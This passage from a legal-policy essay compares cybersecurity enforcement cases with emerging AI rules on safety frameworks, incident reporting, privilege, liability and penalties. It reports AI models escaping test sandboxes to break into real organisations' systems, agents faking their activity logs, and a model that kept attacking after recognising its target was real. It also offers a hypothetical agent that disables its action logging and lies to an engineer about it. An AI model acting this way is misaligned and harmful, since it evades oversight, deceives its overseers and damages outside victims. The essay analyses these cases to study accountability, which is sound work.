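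The proposal has no legal effect yet. The Commission voted 2–0 to seek comment on it, as PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports, and comments closed on 31 July 2026. The FTC does not appear to have adopted or withdrawn it since. Even a final version would carry little formal weight, because a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, according to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026). A court would interpret Section 5 for itself and might also have to consider the First Amendment, since Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argue that the statement would violate free speech and exceed the FTC's powers.

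### Safety frameworks as promises

A frontier developer's safety framework looks a lot like SolarWinds' Security Statement. Outsiders have little way of checking whether either company does what its document describes.

Such a framework would be awkward to enforce under general law. The FTC would have to show that the framework was likely to affect consumers' choices, and few people choose a chatbot because of its maker's policy on biological weapons. It may be easier for the SEC to show that the framework mattered to investors, since a developer's safety record could affect its sales and legal risks. But securities law would help only when the company had misled people who buy its shares or other securities.

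California's SB 53 removes this difficulty for large developers. If a developer fails to follow its own framework, the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to US$1 million per violation without showing that any consumer or investor relied on the framework. The statute separately bans false statements about compliance, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception does not cover failures to follow the framework. A developer that skipped a promised test by oversight might therefore have a defence for telling the public it ran the test, but not for skipping it.

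New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Both laws require a developer to explain how it assesses catastrophic risks, decides whether its protections are sufficient and secures its model weights. These commitments are enforceable, but they need not be demanding, because the developer chooses most of their content.

How a developer words those answers will affect whether anyone can enforce them. A court could readily enforce a commitment to have outside experts test every new model for help with biological weapons before release. It would find a commitment to test "where appropriate" much harder to enforce, for the same reason that the Eleventh Circuit held an order to run a reasonable security programme unenforceable.

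In an early dispute over wording, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk under its framework, and the group argued that the framework therefore required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

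California's Attorney General does not appear to have brought a case over this or any other alleged breach of SB 53. If he does, a court will have to decide whether the developer's own interpretation counts for more than a reasonable outsider's. In FIIG, the parties agreed that the company had failed to carry out its policies, so nobody had to argue about what the policies meant. I think a reasonable outsider's reading should prevail, because the public cannot rely on a promise if the company can decide afterwards what it meant.

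### Whether liability teaches developers to promise less

Suppose two developers release similar models. The first promises in its framework that outside experts will test the model for four weeks, but stops the testing after three. The second promises "appropriate" testing and does two days of it. The first has broken its framework, and the second may not have, although it was far less careful. A lawyer would probably advise the first developer to leave the four-week commitment out of its next framework.

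The cybersecurity cases create the same incentive. Tannenbaum and colleagues advise companies to make sure their public statements match verified technical facts. A company can do that by improving its security or by cutting the statement, which is much cheaper. Engelmayer's ruling would give companies another reason to cut, since SolarWinds escaped liability for its vague statements and could still be held liable only for its specific ones.

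It is hard to tell how much this affects AI developers so far. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. SB 53 became law only that September, so the clause cannot be a response to liability under it. Competition gives developers a reason to keep their promises loose even when nobody can sue them.

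Large developers face some limits on how far they can retreat. SB 53 requires their frameworks to cover a set list of subjects, and they must publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days. Business customers may also insist on specific commitments, since they have the same reason to ask about AI testing as SolarWinds' customers had to ask about passwords.

A company can also reduce its legal risk by writing less down internally. The SEC built much of its case against SolarWinds from candid warnings by Brown and his colleagues, and many security chiefs worried that the case would discourage their teams from looking for weaknesses. An AI developer's safety researchers could face the same pressure. If one of them writes that a promised test is nearly useless, the memo may help the company fix the test, but it may also become the Attorney General's strongest evidence against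 the company.

A regulator could reduce that pressure by treating a candid warning as evidence of care if the company acted on it, and as evidence against the company only if it kept making the same public claim. Laws that require adequate risk management also help where they apply. An Australian financial licensee must meet that requirement even if it makes no promises about security, and if it keeps no records, it would have very little evidence to show a court that it did.

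## Discovering a failure and reporting it

A regulator has to learn that something went wrong before it can read a company's records, and in cybersecurity the news often comes from outside the company. Wyndham's guests complained about fraudulent charges, and LabMD's patient file reached the FTC through a security company. FIIG learned of its breach from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC), a government agency. Attackers who want a ransom also have a reason to reveal an attack. In November 2023, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had not told investors about the attack.

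These cases probably make breaches look easier to notice than they are, since a theft that nobody noticed could not have led to a case. But when someone does notice a theft, the regulator usually starts with an approximate date and some idea of what the thieves took.

### Australian Clinical Labs: 135 days

Australian Clinical Labs heard from its attackers and then twice from the ACSC, but took 135 days to notify the Information Commissioner. The dates in this table come from the Federal Court of Australia's judgment, which relied on facts the company admitted.

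| Date in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 February | A ransom note threatened to publish Medlab's data in 48 hours. StickmanCyber, Clinical Labs' outside security firm, thought this was "merely a scare tactic" and suggested preparing a statement that no data had been lost |
| 1 March | StickmanCyber searched the dark web for stolen data for the last time |
| 2 March | StickmanCyber reported its findings after 44.5 hours of work |
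| 21 March | By this date, Clinical Labs had decided that the attack was not a breach it had to report |
| 25 March | At 5.28 am the ACSC warned that Medlab might be a ransomware victim and that the company might have to notify. At 3.10 pm the chief information officer replied that he did not believe any data had been taken |
| 29 March | The chief information officer told the board much the same |
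| 16 June | At 10.26 am the ACSC reported that about 80 gigabytes of Medlab's data was online. By 2.53 pm the head of technical services had concluded that the company probably had to notify |
| 22 June to 10 July | A law firm reviewed the published data |
| 10 July | Clinical Labs notified the Commissioner |
| 27 October | Clinical Labs announced the attack publicly and apologised |

Under the Privacy Act, a company that knows of reasonable grounds to *suspect* a breach likely to cause serious harm must assess it promptly and take all reasonable steps to finish the assessment within 30 days. Once the company knows of reasonable grounds to *believe* that such a breach has happened, it must send the Commissioner a statement as soon as practicable.

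Justice Halley found that Clinical Labs had grounds for suspicion by 2 March, so the assessment was due by 1 April. The company had reached its conclusion well before then, but its assessment was poor. StickmanCyber had monitored only 3 of at least 127 affected computers and had not looked into whether the Quantum Group usually stole data. It had also checked only one firewall log, about four hours after the ransom note first appeared. Medlab's firewalls kept only an hour of records, so that log could hardly have shown a theft that came before the note.

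Clinical Labs knew how little StickmanCyber had done, and the judge held that it was unreasonable for the company to rely on the firm's reassurance. The company's managers believed no data had been taken, but that did not matter because they knew facts that would have made a reasonable person suspicious. *One cyber incident, many breaches*, by Bloch, Rountree and colleagues, advises companies to question their investigators' findings, including those on whether the law requires them to notify.

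The second duty began on 16 June at the latest. Clinical Labs admitted that it could have sent the Commissioner the statement within two to three days. Justice Halley agreed, because the statement only has to identify the company, describe the breach and the kinds of information involved, and recommend what affected people should do. The head of technical services knew most of this by the afternoon of 16 June. The law firm's review may have helped the company work out which patients to contact, but the company did not need to wait for it before sending the statement.

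Bloch and colleagues note that two to three days is close to the 72-hour limit that a government review of the Act proposed in 2022. That period is not yet a general rule, because nobody argued for a longer one and a company might need more time if it were harder to tell what the thieves had taken.

Medibank acted much faster that same year. It activated its crisis procedures on 12 October 2022 and notified the OAIC and APRA by the next day, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Medibank Private Limited v McClure* (2026). The ransom demand arrived six days later. The OAIC still sued Medibank over its security, so prompt notification does not protect a company from a case about the breach itself.

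### The SEC's four business days

The Australian duties depend on the likely harm to the people whose data was exposed, while the SEC's disclosure rule depends on what matters to investors. Since December 2023, most listed companies have had to disclose a cybersecurity incident publicly within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must decide this "without unreasonable delay", but the rule sets no fixed deadline for the decision. The US Attorney General can postpone disclosure that would seriously threaten national security or public safety.

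A company in Clinical Labs' position could therefore comply with the four-day limit and still report a breach very late. If its managers wrongly concluded in March that no data had been taken, the four days might not start until June. The SEC would have to argue that the decision itself took unreasonably long.

American banks have a shorter deadline of 36 hours to tell their regulators about a serious breach. *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) reports that the regulators have said, in an unenforceable memo, that they will tell banks about breaches of the regulators' own systems within 72 hours.

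Five banking industry trade associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to drop its cyberattack rule, according to SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). In April 2026 they asked again, and said that if the SEC keeps the rule, it should narrow the requirements and add legal protection for forward-looking statements, freewritings.law reports. *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (Pape, 2026) notes that the same groups want Congress to keep a law on confidentially sharing information about threats. They seem to object more to making incidents public than to reporting them.

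The rule appears to remain in force. Early in 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* reported that the SEC had not rolled it back, although lawyers expected less aggressive enforcement. Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026) reported that the SEC planned to propose broader changes to company disclosure in October. The proposal it issued in November, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), covers executives' pay and does not list the cybersecurity rules among those it would amend.

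### What an AI company has to report

Lawmakers have set deadlines for reporting AI incidents that are much like those for data breaches. The rules differ more in what counts as an incident.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an authority such as the police |
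| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident, defined almost identically | 72 hours | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A serious incident | Generally 15 days from becoming aware, 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary code of practice allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |

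In the EU, an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The duty to report these incidents already applies for the most powerful models, but it will have little practical effect for high-risk systems until the rules for those systems begin in December 2027.

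Suppose a frontier developer uses its own model as a coding agent. The agent switches off the program that records its actions, finishes its task, and tells an engineer that the recording failed on its own. A week later, the engineer finds out that this was untrue. The agent did not steal anything or hurt anyone.

In California, this could be a critical safety incident, because the model deceived its developer to get around monitoring and did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. But the developer has to report it only if the way the model deceived it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer might say that the agent was only trying to finish a routine task faster. A critic could reply that a model willing to hide its actions during routine work might also hide something dangerous. Both positions are reasonable, and the developer would choose between them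 privately, before anyone at the state knew about the incident.

New York's definition would raise the same problem and leave less time to report. In the EU, the episode would probably not count as a serious incident, because it led to none of the listed harms.

The result is reversed for the woman whose chatbot was wrong about her medicines. One injury from a wrong answer is far below the American thresholds for catastrophic risk, and nobody lost control of the chatbot. In the EU, her week in hospital could well count as serious harm to health. If the chatbot ran on one of the most powerful models and the model's developer learned of the case, the developer might have to report it to the AI Office.

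The American AI laws also have no counterpart to the first duty that Clinical Labs broke, because neither gives a developer a fixed time to investigate a suspicion. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident, and New York's governor described the 72 hours as starting when the developer determines that one has occurred. A developer could spend two months deciding whether the agent's lie showed increased catastrophic risk and still report on time.

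The state could answer that the developer "discovered" the incident when it learned the facts, however it classified them. Justice Halley's reasoning about suspicion would support this, but he was applying a statute that expressly covers suspicion. A 30-day limit on assessing suspected AI incidents would be simpler, and legislators could copy it from the Privacy Act almost unchanged.

### Failures that look like ordinary results

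A reporting deadline doesn't help if nobody notices the failure. The second premise of the argument from cybersecurity was that people discover AI failures the way they discover breaches, but this is doubtful for many AI failures.

An applicant whom a lending model wrongly refuses gets the same letter as one it rightly refuses. Bias is even harder to detect, because it shows up only across many decisions. Suppose a model approves 70 per cent of applicants from one group and 60 per cent of equally creditworthy applicants from another. An investigator would need roughly 350 applications from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap with a standard statistical test. The lender can run that test on the applications in its database, but an applicant with a single letter cannot.

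Stolen data leaves the company, so the ACSC could learn that Medlab's files were online without help from Clinical Labs. But when a chatbot gives bad advice, the only copies of the conversation may be in the user's account and on the company's servers. Only the company can search all its users' conversations for similar cases. If it has since replaced the model, an outsider who repeats the question may get a different answer.

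Some AI failures do reach the public, however, by several routes.

Users can complain, as they did in April 2025 when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter people and agree with them too readily. They posted examples online, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published an explanation. The complaints worked because the fault affected many people at once and anyone could recognise it.

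Lawsuits can reveal more, because they can give claimants access to the company's records. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, found long conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and sued OpenAI in August 2025. Derek Mobley noticed a possible pattern in hiring software after he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's system and none hired him. He sued Workday, which denies discrimination, and in May 2025 a federal judge allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants too. Few people collect that many decisions from one system, and his results still did not prove bias, but Workday's records might.

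Outside testers sometimes don't need those records. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran 1,270 photographs through three commercial systems that guessed people's gender. The systems misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. This method works well when anyone can use the system and the tester knows the right answers, but it would not work on a bank's internal credit model.

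Developers also disclose failures themselves, as Anthropic did in 2026 after its models broke into outside systems during tests. Such disclosures can be detailed, but the developer chooses what to look for and, when a failure falls below the legal thresholds, what to publish. SB 53 gives regulators two other sources of information. It protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and it requires the state to give the public a way to report critical safety incidents.

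A regulator should therefore expect to hear fairly often about dramatic chatbot failures but rarely about less noticeable errors in automated decisions. For those errors, requiring companies to check their own results regularly and keep the findings would probably work better than waiting for an incident report.

### Who can read the company's own investigation

Once a failure is known, the most useful account of it is often the report the company commissioned to find out what happened. Companies try to withhold these reports from opponents by claiming legal professional privilege, which protects confidential documents if their dominant purpose was to obtain legal advice or to prepare for litigation.

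Medibank's customers brought a class action over the 2022 breach and asked for three reports that the consultancy Deloitte had written. One reviewed the incident, another analysed its root cause, and the third examined whether Medibank had complied with APRA's security standard. Medibank's lawyers had engaged Deloitte and wrote in their letter that the work was for "the dominant purpose" of helping them give legal advice.

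Justice Rofe, who had also decided RI Advice, ruled in March 2025 that the reports were not privileged. On 20 March 2026, three judges refused Medibank permission to appeal. They accepted that Medibank wanted legal advice and that its executives had been honest about this. But Medibank had also told the stock market that the review was "to ensure that we learn from this event", and had shown the draft terms of reference to APRA, which suggested changes. The judges found that the legal purpose did not outweigh the others. Justice Lee wrote that a lawyers' engagement letter has no "talismanic significance", since otherwise privilege would become "a matter of drafting rather than substance".

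Medibank did keep some documents confidential. Allens' *Mixed results in Medibank class action on privilege claims over investigation reports* (2025) explains that Medibank's privilege claims succeeded for narrower work by other consultants, including work on negotiations with the attacker. According to Hall & Wilcox's *Privilege after a cyber attack*, this was the first time a court had accepted privilege over a company's reports on a cyber incident. Optus had lost a similar dispute over its own Deloitte report in 2024.

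An AI developer's incident review would usually look more like the Deloitte reports than the narrow ones. After a chatbot encourages a user to harm himself, the developer would need to know why, even if nobody threatened to sue, so that it could retrain the model, answer regulators and decide whether to withdraw the product. In Australia, sending the review through a law firm would probably not make it privileged. American courts apply different tests but can reach the same result, as in 2020, when a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on its data breach.

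A&O Shearman's *Medibank class action* advises companies to put lawyers, rather than the board, in charge of the investigation, and to limit the consultants' work to what is needed for legal advice. A developer could follow this by commissioning one report for its lawyers and another for its engineers. An opponent in litigation could still obtain the engineers' report, so the company would have a reason to keep it short or leave out the cause. That would be bad for safety because the people fixing the model need the fullest account. Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring a written analysis of the cause after serious incidents, as accident investigators do in aviation.

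Privilege does not normally cover the underlying logs, because a company creates them in the ordinary course of business. A claimant who obtained them could hire an expert to repeat the investigation, but only if the logs still existed. Medlab's firewalls had deleted their logs after an hour. If a developer deletes conversations after 30 days, the records may be gone before a user finds a lawyer.

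## Attackers, suppliers and AI agents: who answers for the harm

Even with complete logs of what happened, people can still dispute who was responsible. In most data breaches a criminal stole the data, so the company can say that the thief caused the harm and would have got in anyway. It may also blame the contractor it hired. AI involves more companies that can blame each other. In 2026, several AI models also broke into outside systems without a human attacker having chosen the victims.

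### A criminal between the failing and the harm

ASIC did not have to prove that better security would have protected FIIG's clients from the theft. The parties agreed only that proper measures would have given FIIG an "increased chance" of stopping it, and the Federal Court of Australia did not quantify the increase.

Suppose good security would have raised FIIG's chance of stopping the thieves from 10 per cent to 40 per cent. The theft would probably still have happened. A client suing for compensation would ordinarily have to show that better security would more likely than not have prevented her loss, so she would fail. ASIC could still win, because the licence duties concern how a firm runs its business, and FIIG would have been in breach even if no one had broken in.

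The loss mattered only when the court considered the penalty. Most of the known financial loss was the roughly A$1.5 million that FIIG spent on remediation. In Clinical Labs, Justice Halley could not quantify the loss, but he found it enough that publishing people's health and financial information could cause them significant harm.

The attacker matters more in the United States, where a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury. In Wyndham, the Third Circuit held that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even if its own conduct was not the most immediate cause. The theft of card numbers was foreseeable, so Wyndham could not avoid liability by blaming the hackers. A bank would be in much the same position if a fraudster tricked its chatbot into revealing account details, because security specialists have warned about such tricks for years.

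### Why a contractor was no defence

The Federal Court of Australia held that Clinical Labs could not rely on StickmanCyber's reassurance when it knew the firm had monitored only 3 of at least 127 affected computers. A company may still use contractors. FIIG could have met its duties by outsourcing its security work, as long as the contractor had the right skills, enough time and clear responsibility. Clinical Labs went wrong by handing over the work without keeping anyone who could handle an incident or question what the contractor reported.

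MinterEllison reads the judgment more broadly and warns that a company will be liable for breaches resulting from a contractor's inadequate investigation. That may be sensible advice, but Justice Halley's reasoning on the investigation depended on what Clinical Labs knew. If StickmanCyber had falsely reported that it had checked all 127 computers, Clinical Labs would have had a much better defence.

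Clinical Labs had also relied on the seller when it bought Medlab's assets. According to MinterEllison, Clinical Labs checked Medlab's security mainly with a questionnaire and knew that Medlab had gone six years without a penetration test, vulnerability assessment or security audit. A buyer can make the seller promise to cover losses from such problems, but MinterEllison warns that this may not make up for the penalties and the damage to the buyer's reputation.

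### A model the buyer cannot inspect

Suppose a private hospital buys an AI model that summarises patients' records for doctors. The hospital cannot see how the developer trained the model, and the developer updates it every month. The developer's test report covers only adults, but the hospital also uses the model on its children's ward.

Like Clinical Labs, the hospital has a supplier's reassurance and knows that the supplier did not check the part that matters. It could check that part itself by running the model on 300 old records of child patients and comparing the results with the doctors' own summaries. If the model leaves out an allergy in 2 per cent of summaries, the chance that at least one of the 300 would show the mistake is over 99 per cent. The hospital could also insist on notice before each update and keep the old version running until it has repeated the test.

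A large developer might refuse to give a small hospital those terms. The hospital could then argue that it had done everything it could, but it could also have kept the model off the children's ward. Under Justice Halley's approach, a court would probably assess the decision to use an untested product there as one of the hospital's steps.

Making hundreds of hospitals run the same tests is wasteful when the developer could run them once. But the Privacy Act puts the duty on the organisation that holds the information, even if another could prevent the problem more cheaply. If a bad summary caused a child to have an allergic reaction, that would not be a security failure, so her parents would probably have to rely on negligence or medical device law.

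A bank has less room to plead ignorance. APRA's operational risk standard, in force since July 2025, requires banks to manage the risks from their important suppliers. If a supplier will not let a bank check a lending model properly, APRA can ask why the bank uses it.

### From the developer to the user

The hospital's model may come to its doctors through several companies. A developer trains a general-purpose model, an application builder turns it into a product for summarising records, the hospital deploys the product, and a doctor uses it. The regulators can reach some of these parties much more easily than others.

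| Party | Who can act against it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The FTC, the SEC if it has misled investors, California's Attorney General under SB 53, and the EU's AI Office | ASIC's licence duties do not normally apply, and SB 53's penalties cover only large frontier developers |
| Application builder | The FTC, and the OAIC if it holds personal information | It usually needs no financial licence, and it may never deal with the people its product affects |
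| Deploying firm | ASIC if it holds a licence, the OAIC for personal information, and the FTC | The FTC has no general power over banks or most non-profit organisations, including many American hospitals |
| User | Usually none of the four agencies, although a professional may answer to a licensing body | An ordinary customer owes no duty to supervise the product |

More than one of these companies can be in breach at once, and in the United States the FTC could sue the developer and the builder together. The greater danger is that none of them is in breach. Suppose an Australian advice firm tests a product thoroughly in March. In April the developer improves the model, and the new version words its answers differently, so the builder's filter stops catching unsuitable recommendations. The firm finds the problem at its next monthly check, but by then some clients have lost money. The advice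 firm is the only company ASIC can easily take action against, and it may well have had adequate controls.

Cybersecurity cases suggest that one way to close this gap is to look at who had control. The FTC pursued Wyndham over hotels it mostly did not own because the company ran their network, and ASIC pursued RI Advice over independent practices that worked under its licence. A developer that runs a model on its own servers would resemble Wyndham, because it can watch how builders use the model, warn them about updates and cut off a dangerous product. A developer that has published its model's weights has given up most of that control. But neither case established a general duty to supervise business customers, and a developer would argue that Wyndham and RI Advice had much closer relationships with the businesses they answered for.

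### Break-ins during tests

If a model does harm before its release, there is no customer at the end of the chain. In 2026, four large developers disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during tests.

| Developer | Whose systems the models entered | How the incident came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible |
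| Anthropic | Three organisations in the first incidents it disclosed | Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's announcement |
| Meta | Another company | Meta announced it on 5 August |
| Google | Three companies | Google confirmed it in September, as The Indian Express reported |

In the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, the models had instructions to practise hacking. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) explains that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to their test, but Anthropic saw no sign that its models were trying to cheat.

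Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. At first, Anthropic could contact only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

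An outside firm, Irregular, supplied the environment for those tests. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Irregular was also behind tests in which models from OpenAI and Meta got into real systems. Meta blamed an error by its testing partner, according to *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026). Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

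Anthropic's attitude is closer to what the Clinical Labs judgment would require, even though Anthropic had a better excuse than Clinical Labs because it did not know the setup was faulty. A regulator would reply that Anthropic could have checked the connection before telling a model to attack systems.

In a separate case, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic trained the model and the institute chose the test conditions, so each could reasonably argue that the other was responsible.

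The known list may also be incomplete. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that independent researchers traced unauthorised actions on those sites to agents that OpenAI seemed to have built.

### What regulators did

Regulators responded quickly, but they do not appear to have taken enforcement action over the break-ins by early December 2026. Fifteen states wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, telling it to preserve its records and to stop the tests that had led to the hack until it could show that it could run them safely, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Later that month, Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI under its consumer protection law. OpenAI said it was conducting a thorough review and would share a technical report with the authorities,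 according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

California's Attorney General also announced an investigation, but the state's AI law, SB 53, was little help. A state official told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law, according to Mission Local. Later that month, the testing group METR reported that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The faked logs might bring the incident under SB 53's clause on deception, if the state could show the increased catastrophic risk that the clause requires.

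On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it had been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies since the summer over risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The FTC has not said which conduct it is examining, so the investigation may go well beyond the break-ins.

The EU may act first. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The office is asking leading developers, among other things, whether they run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

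Formal proceedings could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of annual sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The main legal obstacle is the AI Act's exemption for research. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers tests at all, but people familiar with the Commission's plans said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

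Australia's government responded to the Medicare intrusion mainly by planning new legislation.

### Whether the missing criminal makes AI cases easier

FIIG had some claim to sympathy, because thieves attacked it and Justice Derrington accepted that no company could stop every attack. A developer whose own model breaks into a stranger's server cannot claim sympathy on those grounds, because it built the model, and either it or a firm it hired ran the test and told the model to attack something.

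It may also be easier in AI cases to prove that better precautions would have helped. FIIG admitted only that they would have given it an "increased chance" of stopping the theft. If the machines in Anthropic's tests had really had no internet connection, the models could not have reached the outside organisations in the way they did. Developers may also have a full record of what their models did. Anthropic, for example, traced its first three incidents to six test runs.

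Another practical reason to hold the developer responsible is that nobody else is likely to be. A human hacker commits a crime even if the police never catch him. But computer crime laws generally require intent, and The Record reports that Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there was "no malicious intent" at OpenAI.

A developer could reply that it had no reason to foresee what the model would do. Every company knows that criminals steal data, but nobody at OpenAI programmed its agents to attack Hugging Face or wanted them to. According to KQED, the models "were told to hack" but not to break into another company's servers.

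The strength of this reply depends on how precisely the developer had to foresee the event. Few people would have predicted that about 700 agents would join the attack on Hugging Face, but it is much less surprising that a model instructed to attack would attack something real if it could get out. Courts in negligence cases usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and under that test the developer would probably lose the argument. A developer that repeated the mistake after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July would be in an even worse position, much like Wyndham after its second attack.

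OpenAI may have had an earlier warning, as Mission Local reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The outside researchers who investigated the incident had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the security failures. A regulator with a subpoena could ask what OpenAI knew in May and how it responded.

The cause is harder to prove if the regulator has to explain why the model behaved as it did. In Anthropic's first three incidents, one model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, while another stopped on realising the same thing. A third suspected that it was on the real internet but then reasoned that it was not. The tests differed, so this is not a fair comparison, but the incidents suggest that an open connection does not fully explain the harm. Training probably mattered as well,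 and there is no accepted standard for how cautious training should make a model.

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values or judgement. By September, it had judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. A regulator can avoid most of the dispute over the cause by basing its case on containment. A court could decide whether a test machine could reach the internet, an ordinary question of network security, without deciding why the model attacked. The regulator would still need to check the records against other evidence, since OpenAI's agents had falsified some of theirs.

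Proving causation may therefore be easier than finding a law that protects the victim. The known victims were mostly organisations, not consumers, and a Hugging Face manager said that the agents had read no datasets, models or other user records. MLex (2026) quotes Alan Raul, president of the Future of Privacy Forum, as calling it a "stretch" to apply consumer protection law to an internal test that did not directly affect consumers. He said a creative lawyer could make the argument, but "a wise judge would not accept it".

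Vivian Dong, of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, suggested to MLex that a state could instead compare OpenAI's public statements about safety with what it did. That would avoid the question of who was harmed by the hack, but the state would need a statement specific enough to be false. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, thought attorneys general were freer than private claimants to use consumer law without identifying a particular injured consumer. Raul's objection seems stronger against an unfairness claim than against a deception claim, because the FTC's unfairness test requires an injury to consumers.

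Australian privacy rules require whoever holds personal information to secure it, so if an AI agent got into a company through a weak password, the OAIC could investigate the victim. It might also be able to act against the agent's developer, because a different privacy principle requires organisations to collect personal information only by lawful and fair means. To do so, the OAIC would have to persuade a court that a developer "collects" information when its agent takes it without anyone's knowledge. Australia's planned security duties would avoid that argument because they would apply while a developer is still building and testing a model.

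## How penalties are set and whether they deter

Australian judges give reasons for the penalties they set, while American agencies mostly negotiate theirs and explain little. The Australian cases are therefore a better guide to the penalty a company might face for an AI failure, even though the companies in the main cybersecurity cases all agreed to the amount.

### How an Australian judge chooses a figure

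Australian courts impose civil penalties mainly, and perhaps only, for deterrence. They treat a penalty as a price on breaking the law, which must be high enough to deter both the defendant (specific deterrence) and others (general deterrence).

The judge looks first at the maximum penalty the statute allows, multiplied by the number of breaches. Courts call the maximum a "yardstick" because it shows how seriously Parliament takes the conduct. Under the course of conduct principle, the judge avoids punishing a company repeatedly for breaches that came from the same failing. The judge also considers how long the breaches lasted, whether they were deliberate, the harm, the company's size and record, and how far it cooperated. Finally, the judge checks that the total is "just and appropriate".

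Judges weigh these factors all at once, without a formula, in what the courts call "instinctive synthesis", so a reader of the judgment can see which factors counted but not how much each one did. If the parties propose an agreed penalty, the judge asks only whether it falls within the range a court could properly have chosen. That range can be wide, and a regulator that wants to avoid a trial has a reason to accept a figure near the bottom.

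### FIIG: A$2.5 million out of A$41.25 million

FIIG admitted three breaches, each with a maximum penalty of A$13.75 million, so the Federal Court of Australia could have imposed up to A$41.25 million. It approved A$2.5 million, about 6 per cent of that.

Justice Derrington gave several reasons for setting the penalty far below the maximum. The three breaches overlapped, since all came at least partly from the same missing security measures. FIIG had not broken the law deliberately, had no record of similar conduct and had cooperated from an early stage. The judge endorsed a "substantial discount" for cooperation but did not say how large it was.

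He also took into account that FIIG itself had borne most of the known financial loss. The penalty might have been higher if others had borne it. AI companies will often be unable to use this argument. When a lender's model wrongly refuses people loans, for example, the applicants bear most of the loss.

The penalty was about 20 per cent of FIIG's net assets and 8 per cent of its annual turnover, which the judge thought enough to sting. It was about twice the A$1.2 million that adequate security would have cost FIIG over the four years.

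### Clinical Labs: a maximum of A$495 billion

At the time of the Medlab attack, the maximum penalty for a serious interference with privacy was A$2.22 million for a company. But the Privacy Act refers to the privacy of "an individual", and Justice Halley agreed with the parties that Clinical Labs had committed a separate breach for each of the 223,000 people whose data it had failed to protect. The maximum total penalty was therefore A$495 billion, nearly 500 times the company's revenue that year.

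The Federal Court of Australia approved an agreed penalty of A$4.2 million for them, about A$19 a person and less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of the maximum. A penalty a hundred times larger would still have been less than a tenth of 1 per cent, so a maximum this high cannot help a judge choose between A$4 million and A$400 million.

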